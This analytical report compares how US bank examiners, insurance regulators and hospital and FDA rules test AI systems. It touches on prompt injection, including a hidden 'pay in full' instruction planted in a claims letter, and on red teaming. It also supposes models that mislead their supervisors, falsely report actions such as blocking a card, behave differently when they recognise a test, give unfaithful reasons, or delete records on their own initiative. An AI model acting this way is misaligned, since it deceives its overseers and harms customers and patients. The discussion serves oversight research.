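The same language model could support a use in every row, so the examiner has to look at the deployed configuration and could conclude very little from a vendor's score for the base model. The bank's assistant probably belongs in Tier 2 if it sends messages to customers on its own, and would move to Tier 1 if the bank let it release fraud holds.

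Steptoe lists the seven factors that determine the tier: the consequences of a decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Measured behavior is not among them. An assistant that resists 99% of prompt injections would land in the same tier as one that resists 70% if they had the same permissions, so a bank can't get a lower tier by buying the better-behaved model. Leaving behavior out is defensible because the tier determines how closely to examine a system, and a good score should not exempt a system from examination.

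### Testing within the Assurance pillar

Testing is one of the four components of the Assurance pillar, and an analysis in the National Law Review names four testing methods. In adversarial testing, staff give the system inputs designed to make it fail. In red teaming, a team acts as an attacker and changes tactics as it learns. Subjective testing relies on human judgment where no single answer is right, as with the tone of a reply to a customer in debt. In "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, another language model grades the system's answers.

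An AI model used as a judge can grade far more conversations than staff could read, but its false alarms may outnumber the real errors it finds. Suppose a bank's assistant gets 3% of its answers wrong, and the judge catches 80% of those errors but also flags 5% of the correct answers. The judge will flag about 7.3% of all answers, and two-thirds of those flags will be false alarms. If the bank reported 7.3% as its error rate, it would be reporting more than twice the true rate. Staff can estimate the judge's accuracy by grading a sample themselves, and an examiner could reasonably ask whether they did.

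The OCC recognizes that language models need different tests from models that predict loan defaults. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC encourages tests that account for hallucinations (invented statements), adversarial inputs, changes in a model's behavior, and different answers to similar prompts. A bank following this advice would ask the model about the overdraft fee in twenty wordings and repeat the test after each update. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may vary with the materiality of the use.

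Examiners would read the bank's results from such tests, and nothing in the law firms' accounts suggests that they would run the tests themselves. Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show how they approve, test, monitor and control their important systems, with materials such as validation results, limits on autonomous actions, override procedures and incident records.

Examiners worked in much the same way under SR 11-7, but the evidence was easier to check. Anyone with the default forecast and the count of actual defaults can compare the two. A report that 500 attacks on an AI assistant failed could mean that the assistant is strong or that the attackers were weak. To tell which, an examiner would need to read the attacks and know enough to judge how good they were.

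The OCC sets no pass mark, but Mayer Brown reports that it suggests banks define a system's limits "in terms that can be tested", which could lead a bank to set its own. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer-service agent that may answer account inquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds. A tester can try 300 ways of persuading such an agent to waive a fee, knowing beforehand that the acceptable number of successes is zero. Tone and helpfulness can't be reduced to a rule like that, so the bank would still have to choose and defend a threshold for them.

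### Where deception fits

The framework covers robustness best among the behaviors a buyer might worry about, by addressing prompt injection and varied outputs. It covers deception mainly in the legal sense. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC warns of outputs that are "materially inaccurate, misleading, or inconsistent with product terms" and singles out hallucinations on matters such as account status. Steptoe links such errors to federal prohibitions on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Those laws protect customers from the bank, and a bank can break them without intending to deceive anyone.

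None of the sixteen components mentions the risk that a model misleads the people who supervise it. The National Law Review analysis highlights hallucinations, prompt injection, changes made by vendors, sensitive information in prompts and logs, and systems that keep running while they take inappropriate actions. An examiner could follow up on every item on that list without asking whether the model accurately reports its work to its supervisors.

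Some of the suggested controls would catch deception anyway. The false report of a blocked card is a wrong statement about account status, and records of tool calls would expose it. According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC also says that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. That encourages a bank to compare what an agent did with what it had permission to do, which is much safer than relying on the agent's own summary. But a bank that found the false report would probably log it as an error to correct. It would have no particular reason to check whether the assistant makes such reports more often when it is unlikely to be caught.

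### The vendor and the vendor's vendor

Most banks buy these systems, so what they can check depends largely on what the vendor lets them see. Information-security reviews typically use material such as a SOC 2 report, but the OCC acknowledges that these reviews and conventional service-level agreements may not cover the risks. The reason, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, is that a vendor may change its product or the underlying model, or deploy agents inside the bank's systems, while the old contract stays in force.

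Besides notice of changes and liability for errors, the OCC suggests that banks consider whether they can see what a vendor's agents do, and whether they have the right to monitor, test, restrict or terminate the service. The right to test is easy to overlook, but without written permission a bank could be locked out of its own assistant during a red-team exercise, because the vendor's security team may not be able to tell the testers from real attackers.

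The vendor has often built its product on another company's model, and the bank has no contract with that company. The National Law Review calls this a fourth-party arrangement and stresses that the bank stays fully accountable if the system fails. The model's developer may not know that the bank uses it. If the developer releases an update, the vendor might hear about it that day, while the bank might not hear until the next quarterly meeting.

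Mayer Brown expects the framework to affect vendors that the OCC does not supervise, because banks may check vendors' contracts against what they need to show examiners. This is probably the framework's best chance of changing how vendors behave. It will work better for large banks than for small ones, which may have to accept a vendor's standard terms or go without the product.

### What examiners ask and what they can insist on

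Examiners had begun asking about AI before the framework appeared. Reuters reported in October 2026 that all three federal banking agencies were asking about banks' AI controls, according to Crowell & Moring. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the regulators of state-chartered banks, had published its own framework in September, which Steptoe describes as a risk-based approach for state examiners. The software inventories that state examiners may request would not show how a bank's AI behaves. New York's Department of Financial Services came a little closer to testing in a May 2026 advisory, which said secure programming may include extra testing of AI-generated code before a company uses it.

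A bank that gives a poor answer may face no formal consequence. An examiner who wants something fixed relies mainly on a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address. New OCC and FDIC standards for these findings took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the OCC published its framework. According to Crowell & Moring, a finding now requires either an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. A possible future violation or a departure from the framework is not enough by itself.

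An examiner who learns that the bank never tested its assistant against prompt injection can raise the concern, but to make a formal finding, the examiner would have to argue that the omission is imprudent and financially material. That argument should be easier to make for an agent that moves money than for one that answers questions. If the bank's records later show that the assistant misquoted the overdraft fee to 3,000 customers, the examiner may have a violation to cite, but only after those customers were misinformed.

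The agencies raised the bar deliberately. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes the reforms as an attempt to prioritize real financial risks over process and documentation, after examinations had become more of a "check-the-box" exercise. But examiners with less power to demand documents also have less power to demand a bank's red-team reports and the tests behind them. Mondaq adds that staff cuts have reduced the number of experienced examiners, which will make it harder to judge the quality of a red team's work.

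Large banks have more reason to be careful. The OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

### Whether banks should run the tests

The OCC has good reasons to leave testing to banks. Overdraft fees and the tools an assistant can use differ from bank to bank, so a single federal test would miss most of what matters to a particular bank's customers. Tests also go out of date, and the OCC already expects to update its framework regularly. If the OCC ran the tests, a bank whose assistant later harmed customers could also cite the passing grade in its defense.

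Banks can run many tests without access to a model's internals, so the usual objection that they lack the access to test models properly is often overstated. SR 11-7 assumed that banks could learn a lot about a secret model by varying its inputs. Limited access is a bigger problem when a bank wants to know whether the model has changed since the last test, what the developer's unpublished tests found, or whether the model behaved well because it recognized a test. Contract terms can fix the first problem, but the other two need someone with far more leverage over the developer than a single bank has.

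Examiners have broad legal authority to see a bank's records, but under the current rules they can't easily make a bank run a test that it chose not to run. A modest change would be to expect test results for Tier 1 and Tier 2 uses but let the bank choose the tests, which would keep most of the flexibility the OCC argues for. The tests would still add costs, and a community bank with few technical staff might have to pay its vendor or an outside firm to run them.

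Authority over developers is less certain. The Bank Service Company Act allows the agencies to examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but it is unclear how far this authority extends to a developer whose only contract is with the bank's vendor.

If 400 banks use assistants built on the same model, a new kind of prompt injection could work against many of them at once, even if every bank had tested thoroughly for the attacks it knew about and its file showed no problems. The Federal Reserve's guidance warns of a similar danger within a single bank, where several models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods can fail together. A bank can look for this among its own models, but only a supervisor sees the files of all 400 banks. The supervisor could compare their test results only if the banks had run similar tests and recorded them in a similar way.

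## Insurance regulators' evaluation tool and bias tests

American insurance regulators have written a common questionnaire about AI that any state can send to an insurer. States, rather than the federal government, supervise insurance companies. Each state's insurance department runs financial examinations to check whether a company can pay its claims, and market conduct examinations to check whether it treats customers lawfully. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members head those departments, writes model laws, bulletins and handbooks that states can choose to adopt. When a trade group asked in November 2025 whether a trial of the questionnaire would be mandatory, Pennsylvania's commissioner replied that the NAIC had no authority to bind the states, according to minutes in the NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025).

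An insurer that buys a model is responsible for what the model does. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* quotes the NAIC's position that state insurance law applies in the same way whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision. If a health insurer buys software that wrongly turns down requests for surgery, the state insurance department will pursue the insurer. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin sets out its expectations for governance, documentation, testing and oversight of vendors. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

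### What insurers must state and hand over

The NAIC first called its questionnaire the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in 2026. Examiners may use all of it, part of it or none. Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) released at the end of August, has four exhibits:

| Exhibit | What the insurer states | What it may have to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| A: Extent of use | How many AI systems it runs in each part of the business, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial effect | An inventory of models with a risk level for each; an explanation of how it assesses risk |
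| B: Governance | Who runs its AI program, what the board hears, and how it validates its own systems and its vendors' | The written program, with page references in the checklist version |
| C: High-risk models | Each model's version, purpose, limitations, origin and last test date; how the insurer tests and monitors it; any regulatory action over it | Its risk assessment and inventory, if it has not already supplied them |
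| D: Data | Which of 24 listed kinds of data a model uses, from weather to voice analysis, and who supplied them | A data dictionary, if the regulator asks for one |

None of the exhibits has the regulator run a model or repeat an insurer's test. Exhibit C comes closest to checking what a model does, because it requires the insurer to discuss how it tests the model's outputs for things such as accuracy, unfair discrimination and drift (a decline in performance as conditions change). The form doesn't require a score, so an insurer could write that it tested its claims model in June and describe the method without disclosing that the model misread one claim in twelve. The examiner would then have to think to ask for the results, as a good one would.

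The insurer also sets the criteria for calling a model high-risk and does the initial classification. But regulators can request the reasoning and the full inventory, so a company would have some trouble passing off a model that denies claims as office software.

Later drafts made insurers' answers easier to check. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that regulators now request supporting documents alongside questions throughout the exhibits. They also ask which model changes prompt the insurer to validate the model again, and how the insurer learns of changes to a vendor's model. The NAIC relies on its existing examination handbooks for guidance on how much corroboration is enough.

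Version 7.0 includes guidance on human review, where regulators come close to looking at outcomes. They would consider whether reviewers have the authority and experience to overrule a system, and whether they do so, as measured by override and escalation rates. If claims adjusters overrule an AI recommendation in 2 cases out of 1,000, the recommendations may be excellent, or the adjusters may be approving whatever appears on the screen. The insurer can't tell which from the override rate alone, but it could find out by adding 50 deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the adjusters catch.

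### The twelve-state pilot

The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), a plan circulated in February, listed ten states. California and Louisiana then joined, and the pilot ran from March to September 2026. Some states added the tool's questions to examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned insurers that a state could make participation mandatory.

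The results announced so far are mostly changes to the questions. Regulators clarified definitions, separated AI models from the larger systems that contain them, and asked explicitly for model inventories. The answers stay confidential under each state's examination law. That protects trade secrets, but customers and other insurers considering the same vendor can't find out from the pilot whether a model performed badly.

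Trade groups objected to the tool from the start. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted the NAIC to drop Exhibit D and leave financial risk out of the tool. A member company of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked for Exhibits A, C and D to cover only high-risk systems, and said it might be unable to supply the data details for a system licensed from a vendor. A regulator has good reason to want to know if an insurer can't find out what data its vendor's model uses. But this information is hard to get for large language models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data in detail.

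Version 7.0 makes some of the changes industry wanted. It limits Exhibit D to high-risk models and lets regulators exclude older, transparent techniques such as generalized linear models, the standard equations for setting many insurance prices. But regulators kept the questions about unsanctioned AI use and general-purpose assistants, and they kept financial and consumer risk in one tool. A staff member explained at the December 2025 meeting that regulators lacked the resources for separate tools, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026). Departments without the resources for two tools are unlikely to be running their own tests of language models.

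More than 20 comment letters on version 6.0 arrived in October. The working group planned to put version 7.0 up for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in Texas on 14–17 November, according to Legal 500.

Some of the comments would have moved the tool towards testing. Suggestions on an earlier draft, summarised by the NAIC, included testing automated processes end to end, because checks of the model alone could miss failures. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, made a related point to the regulators in August. He cited work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks, without retraining, after researchers raised the models' computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. An insurer that approves a model and later gives it more time, tools or permissions may be running a riskier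 system under the old approval.

Imsirovic also said that insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is in the loop. They mostly tell him this in conversation, and he said he had not seen much documentation.

At the same meeting, Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov worried that an agent trying to be helpful might delete a company's claims records to free up storage. Exhibit B includes a question about how the insurer assesses autonomy and reversibility, but the insurer can answer it by describing a policy, without testing what the agent deletes when a disk is full.

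### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Insurance regulators have gone much further in measuring one kind of behavior, unfair discrimination. Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms and models that draw on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or other protected traits. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance circulated a draft rule that would require life insurers to test for racial gaps.

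Life insurers generally don't record applicants' race, so under the draft they would estimate it from names and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. For example, if 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, the odds that the applicant is Black start at 40 to 60. If a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighborhood, the odds become 120 to 60, a 67% probability. The applicant's first name then adjusts the odds in the same way.

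The insurer would compare Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with White applicants on approval rates and on the premium per $1,000 of cover. It would use regression to hold constant the type and size of policy and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. If a gap was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points for approvals, or 5% for premiums, the insurer would have to test whether the outside data contributed to it.

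For example, an insurer might approve 1,800 of 2,000 White applicants (90%) and 415 of 500 Black applicants (83%). This example omits the regression and assumes the two groups are otherwise alike. The 7-point gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance would very rarely produce it, and the insurer has to investigate. If the insurer approved 86% of Black applicants, the gap would still be statistically significant, but the insurer could stop because the gap would be only 4 points.

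The result also depends on the number of applicants. A company with a tenth as many could have the same 7-point gap, but its standard error would be about 5.7 points. The gap would not be statistically significant, and the company would not have to do any further work, even if the gap was real.

Errors in estimating race can also hide a gap. Suppose the first insurer assigns each applicant to their most likely racial group, and 30% of those it labels Black are White. If its other labels are right and the errors are unrelated to approval, the true 7-point gap will appear as 4.9 points. That is just under the trigger, so the insurer would find nothing to investigate even though it followed the method correctly.

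Even so, this is a real behavioral test. The insurer runs it on decisions its own working system made about actual applicants, and the regulator sets the trigger before anyone sees the results. None of the bank guidance on chatbots requires as much.

Colorado's testing rule has not taken effect and appears to have remained a draft for three years. The state does have a governance rule in force, which covers committees, policies and documentation. Colorado adopted it for life insurers in 2023 and later extended it to auto and health insurance. Mondaq was therefore too sweeping when it reported in autumn 2026 that Colorado had yet to adopt implementing rules. It also described uncertainty about AI regulation in the state generally.

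### New York's approach, and the quarrel over "bias"

New York's Department of Financial Services took a looser approach in its Circular Letter 2024-7, which covers AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. The department expects an insurer to assess whether a system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should establish whether the effect has a legitimate, lawful and fair reason, and then look for a less discriminatory alternative that would still meet its business need. The insurer should do this before using the system and regularly afterwards, even if it relies on a vendor.

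The department suggests several statistical measures but sets no threshold, and the choice of measure can decide whether an insurer appears to pass. One suggested measure, the adverse impact ratio, divides one group's approval rate by another's. For the insurer above, the ratio is 83/90, or 0.92, well above the 0.8 that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. But if 10% of White applicants and 6% of Black applicants receive a discount, the gap of 4 points would pass a 5-point test, while the ratio is 0.6, below 0.8. An insurer that could choose its measure after seeing the data could probably find one that gave a favorable result, so an examiner should ask when the insurer chose its measure.

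Trade groups dispute whether such gaps are the right thing to measure. When the NAIC adopted its model bulletin, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies objected that "bias" was not the standard in insurance law, as reported in ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text*. The established rule for property and casualty insurers is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Traditionally, a price difference is considered unfair when it does not reflect a difference in expected cost, so insurers could legally charge two groups different average premiums.

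The objection is a good reason not to treat every gap as a violation, but a much weaker reason not to measure gaps, since an insurer can't explain a difference it never looked for. Under both Colorado's draft and New York's letter, a gap is the start of an inquiry. The NAIC, by contrast, recently dropped a question from version 7.0 of its supplement about testing for "proxy relationships", where a seemingly neutral input such as a ZIP code stands in for race. Industry groups had opposed the question. Examiners can still ask about unfair discrimination in general, but a company that has never run a proxy test is less likely to have to say so.

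### Registering the vendors

The NAIC is also developing a framework for the companies that sell data and models to insurers. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* predicts that it will bring closer oversight of these products, and stresses that insurers will remain responsible for what they buy. The approach under discussion centers on registration and disclosure. A vendor would tell regulators what it supplies and how it governs its products, and regulators could question it directly.

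Registration would be useful because a vendor that refuses to answer an insurer's questions may find it harder to refuse a state's. Regulators could also see how many insurers use the same product and so share its weaknesses, a risk that also applies to banks using the same model. But registration would not show how often a claims model misreads medical records, which someone would have to measure by testing the model on them.

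### Why discrimination became measurable

Discrimination was easier to test for than robustness or deception, partly because insurers had a legal duty to avoid unfair discrimination long before these AI systems existed. Regulators only had to argue about how to detect it. Insurers also had the data, because they routinely record every approval and premium, much as a bank doing outcomes analysis records every default. And although nobody agrees on the ideal metric, a difference between two approval rates is simple enough for a regulator to write into a rule.

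Robustness tests lack most of this. An insurer's records contain many claims but don't mark which uploaded letters held a hidden instruction to pay in full. Like a bank testing its chatbot, the insurer has to write the attacks itself. Even the bias tests fit newer systems poorly. If a language model summarizes claims for an adjuster and leaves out some people's accounts of pain, the harm may never show up as a clear difference in approvals. To detect this, the insurer would have to run the same claim through the model under different names and compare the summaries.

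Insurers have at least a partial legal duty not to deceive claimants, because state laws on claims handling generally forbid them to misrepresent policy terms. They can also use their own records to identify some false statements. If a claims assistant tells 1,000 people that it has forwarded their documents to an adjuster, the insurer can check its claims system and count how many of those statements were false, just as a bank can check a reported card block against its log. That would take much less statistical work than estimating an applicant's race from a surname. Neither the NAIC's exhibits nor Colorado's draft calls for this count.

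## Hospitals that buy clinical AI

An American hospital can buy an AI tool and use it for years without checking whether its predictions were right, because few rules require the check. Hospitals often have the information to do it. If software warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the patient's record will usually show within days whether it happened. The hospital can then compare warnings with diagnoses, much as a bank doing outcomes analysis compares predicted defaults with real ones.

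Four kinds of check may apply to a clinical AI product in the United States:

| Check | What it examines | Who runs any tests | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Evidence that a product is safe and effective for a stated use | The manufacturer, whose results the FDA reviews | In force, but many decision-support tools fall outside it |
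| Federal certification of health-record software | Functions, security and data exchange, plus facts about decision-support tools | The developer reports its own results for AI tools | Duty to disclose those facts ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | How a hospital governs and monitors AI | The hospital or its vendor | Voluntary |
| The hospital's own validation | The tool's outputs on the hospital's patients | The hospital | Common but uneven |

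### FDA review and the software outside it

The FDA reviews many medical devices before companies sell them, and software can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A company whose software flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans would typically test it on several hundred scans that radiologists have already read, then tell the FDA what share of the bleeds the software found and how many false alarms it raised. Most makers of AI devices have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is easier than proving that patients do better with it.

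The FDA generally reads these results without running the software itself. It still gets evidence of how the finished product behaves, and it can keep the product off the market if that evidence is weak. Bank examiners and insurance departments don't have that power over a company that sells chatbots. For models that change after approval, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another review.

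Many tools never go through this process. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results, and support a health professional's decision about care. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

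In January 2026, the FDA changed how it interprets these conditions. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency became more willing to accept software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It also added examples that may affect language models that summarize medical information. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says the FDA reversed its 2022 position on two uses in radiology.

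The FDA's position on software for urgent decisions is now unclear. Its 2022 guidance treated sepsis alarm software as a device. In 2026 the FDA removed most of the language that automatically put time-critical software under review, but kept at least one passage to the same effect, possibly by mistake, according to National Law Review. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies.

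Language models used in the same hospital can therefore have very different legal status. A model that reads CT scans needs FDA review. A model that drafts the doctor's note from a consultation generally does not, as long as it only records what happened. An assistant that reads a patient's chart and suggests a drug, with links to the guideline it used, probably doesn't need review either. A chatbot that gives the same advice directly to patients doesn't qualify for this exclusion, which covers only software for health professionals.

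The condition on independent review is hard to apply to language models. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises companies to consider whether clinicians have enough access to training data to review a recommendation properly. A model can also give reasons that had little to do with its answer. Suppose an assistant recommends a blood thinner because an earlier note did, but explains the choice by citing the patient's heart rhythm. A doctor who checks the explanation may find it medically sound and approve a recommendation that the model had copied. The exclusion works as Congress intended only if the model's account of its reasons is accurate, and the FDA does not check this for excluded software.

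### The repeal of the disclosure duty

From January 2025, hospitals had another federal source of information about these tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software hospitals use to keep patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. About 99% of hospitals reported having certified software in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

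Developers of certified software had to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the duty probably also covered language models that a certified developer supplied to support decisions. So a hospital could get performance figures for a tool that the FDA had never reviewed.

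Developers chose the tests and reported their own results, so the disclosures were not an independent test. ONC set no minimum score, and developers could mark some items, including validation on outside data, as unavailable. But the rule also required developers to analyze and manage the risks of their predictive tools. Robustness, which rules about buying AI seldom mention, was one of the characteristics they had to consider.

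ONC repealed both duties in its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective two months later. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts after public comment, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34. It kept the privacy and security criteria for record software, which it had also proposed to remove, but not the AI disclosures that told hospitals how well the software's predictions worked. The American Hospital Association had asked it to keep both, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

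ONC gave three main reasons for removing the AI disclosures, according to Nonalgorithmic: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first reason seems true, but clinicians aren't the main readers. Nurses don't read a vendor's security audit either, yet the hospital still needs it to decide whether to buy. A large majority of commenters opposed removing the disclosures, and some argued that the main readers are hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams.

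The third reason is weaker still, because many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review. The main federal requirement for those tools is the discrimination rule, under which hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination. The rule does not cover a sepsis alert that performs equally badly for all patients.

Under HTI-5, developers will also sign a statement attesting to their design process instead of doing summative testing, which required them to watch clinicians carry out tasks on finished record software and report how they did. Those tests could reveal, for example, that doctors kept selecting the wrong dose from a crowded menu. Developers will no longer submit plans for testing their certified products in real settings, and will report results only for certain data connections, though testing in real settings mostly checked whether systems could exchange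 records.

A hospital can still use its purchase contract to demand the 31 facts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital group might get them, but a rural hospital has less bargaining power if replacing its only record system would take years and a great deal of money. ONC expects developers to spend their savings on innovation rather than lower prices, so the hospital may pay the same fee and have to gather the evidence itself. ONC might return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) calls it unclear whether new disclosure requirements will follow.

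### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known argument for testing a model on a hospital's own patients is based on a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using it, although there was little public, independent evidence of its accuracy. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against the records of Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

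Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed the other 1,709, or 67% of all sepsis cases. About 88% of its alerts were false alarms, so a doctor would have had to examine roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In only 183 of the cases it caught had doctors not given antibiotics in time. An alert can help these patients most, since the others were already getting treatment.

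Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it said customers should before using it. The objection has some merit, since a different threshold would have produced fewer false alarms or fewer missed cases. But reducing one kind of error this way increases the other, and changing the threshold doesn't change the area under the curve. The objection also supports local testing, because a hospital can't tune a model without first measuring how it performs.

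Epic later overhauled the model. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, changed the data the model used, and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before relying on it. STAT had earlier found that the original model treated an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion.

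Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, again with Epic's model at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A vendor could truthfully quote the 0.87 to a hospital that needs to know the 0.53, and a hospital that repeated the vendor's method on its own records would get a similarly flattering result.

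### What hospitals test

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) reported the first detailed national figures on local testing in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, using 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the developer of their health-record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. As a share of all the hospitals, about 40% had checked a model's accuracy locally and 29% had checked for bias.

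Hospitals were more likely to test models if they had higher operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. The hospitals least able to test a model therefore often bought it ready-made from the company that supplied their records system.

In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, ONC reported higher rates from the 2024 survey. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and that 82% of those hospitals evaluated its accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after installation. The one-year increases of 21 points for accuracy and 30 for bias are large enough that they may partly reflect how each analysis counted the answers. Hospitals also describe their own practice in these surveys without reporting results, so one that ran a year of past admissions through its sepsis model and one that spot-checked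 30 alerts could both say they had evaluated accuracy.

Small hospitals may also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy well. A rural hospital with 300 admissions a year would have 21 sepsis cases if its rate were 7%, as at Michigan. If the model catches 7 of them, its true detection rate probably lies between 17% and 55%. Even careful staff couldn't distinguish a poor model from a fairly useful one with so few cases. Several small hospitals could pool their results, or the vendor could publish results from similar hospitals, which is the kind of information the repealed disclosures were meant to provide.

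The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, could do more to spread local testing than anyone else outside government. In September 2025, the Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. They recommend that hospitals set up AI governance, protect patient data, train staff, assess risks and bias, monitor quality and report safety incidents confidentially. They also encourage hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own.

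This advice is sensible and would have helped a hospital considering Epic's model in 2021. But a hospital can follow much of it by forming committees and writing policies, the guidance sets no minimum score, and compliance is voluntary. The Joint Commission could change that by requiring local validation for accreditation, which hospitals commonly rely on to qualify for Medicare. Small hospitals would have good reason to object unless someone helped them with the analysis.

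### Language models and altered inputs

The surveys mainly cover models that predict an event, such as sepsis or readmission. Language models have since spread quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that about 32% of hospitals used generative AI within their record software in 2024. Researchers have tested many such models for robustness, and the results would worry a buyer.

Changing how a patient's message is written can alter some models' advice, even when the medical facts stay the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors and extra spaces to patients' messages, made the writer sound uncertain or dramatic, or removed references to gender. The four models they tested became about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage the problem at home. A hospital that tested such a model only on tidy messages would overestimate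 how safely it advises real patients, particularly those who are frightened or write English with difficulty.

Models can also repeat false details, which are common in real records. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), writing in *Communications Medicine*, gave six models 300 invented cases that each included one made-up test, symptom or disease. The models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A prompt that told them to use only validated information cut the average from 66% to 44%. The prompt is part of the deployed configuration, so a hospital would need to know whether its vendor used a similar one.

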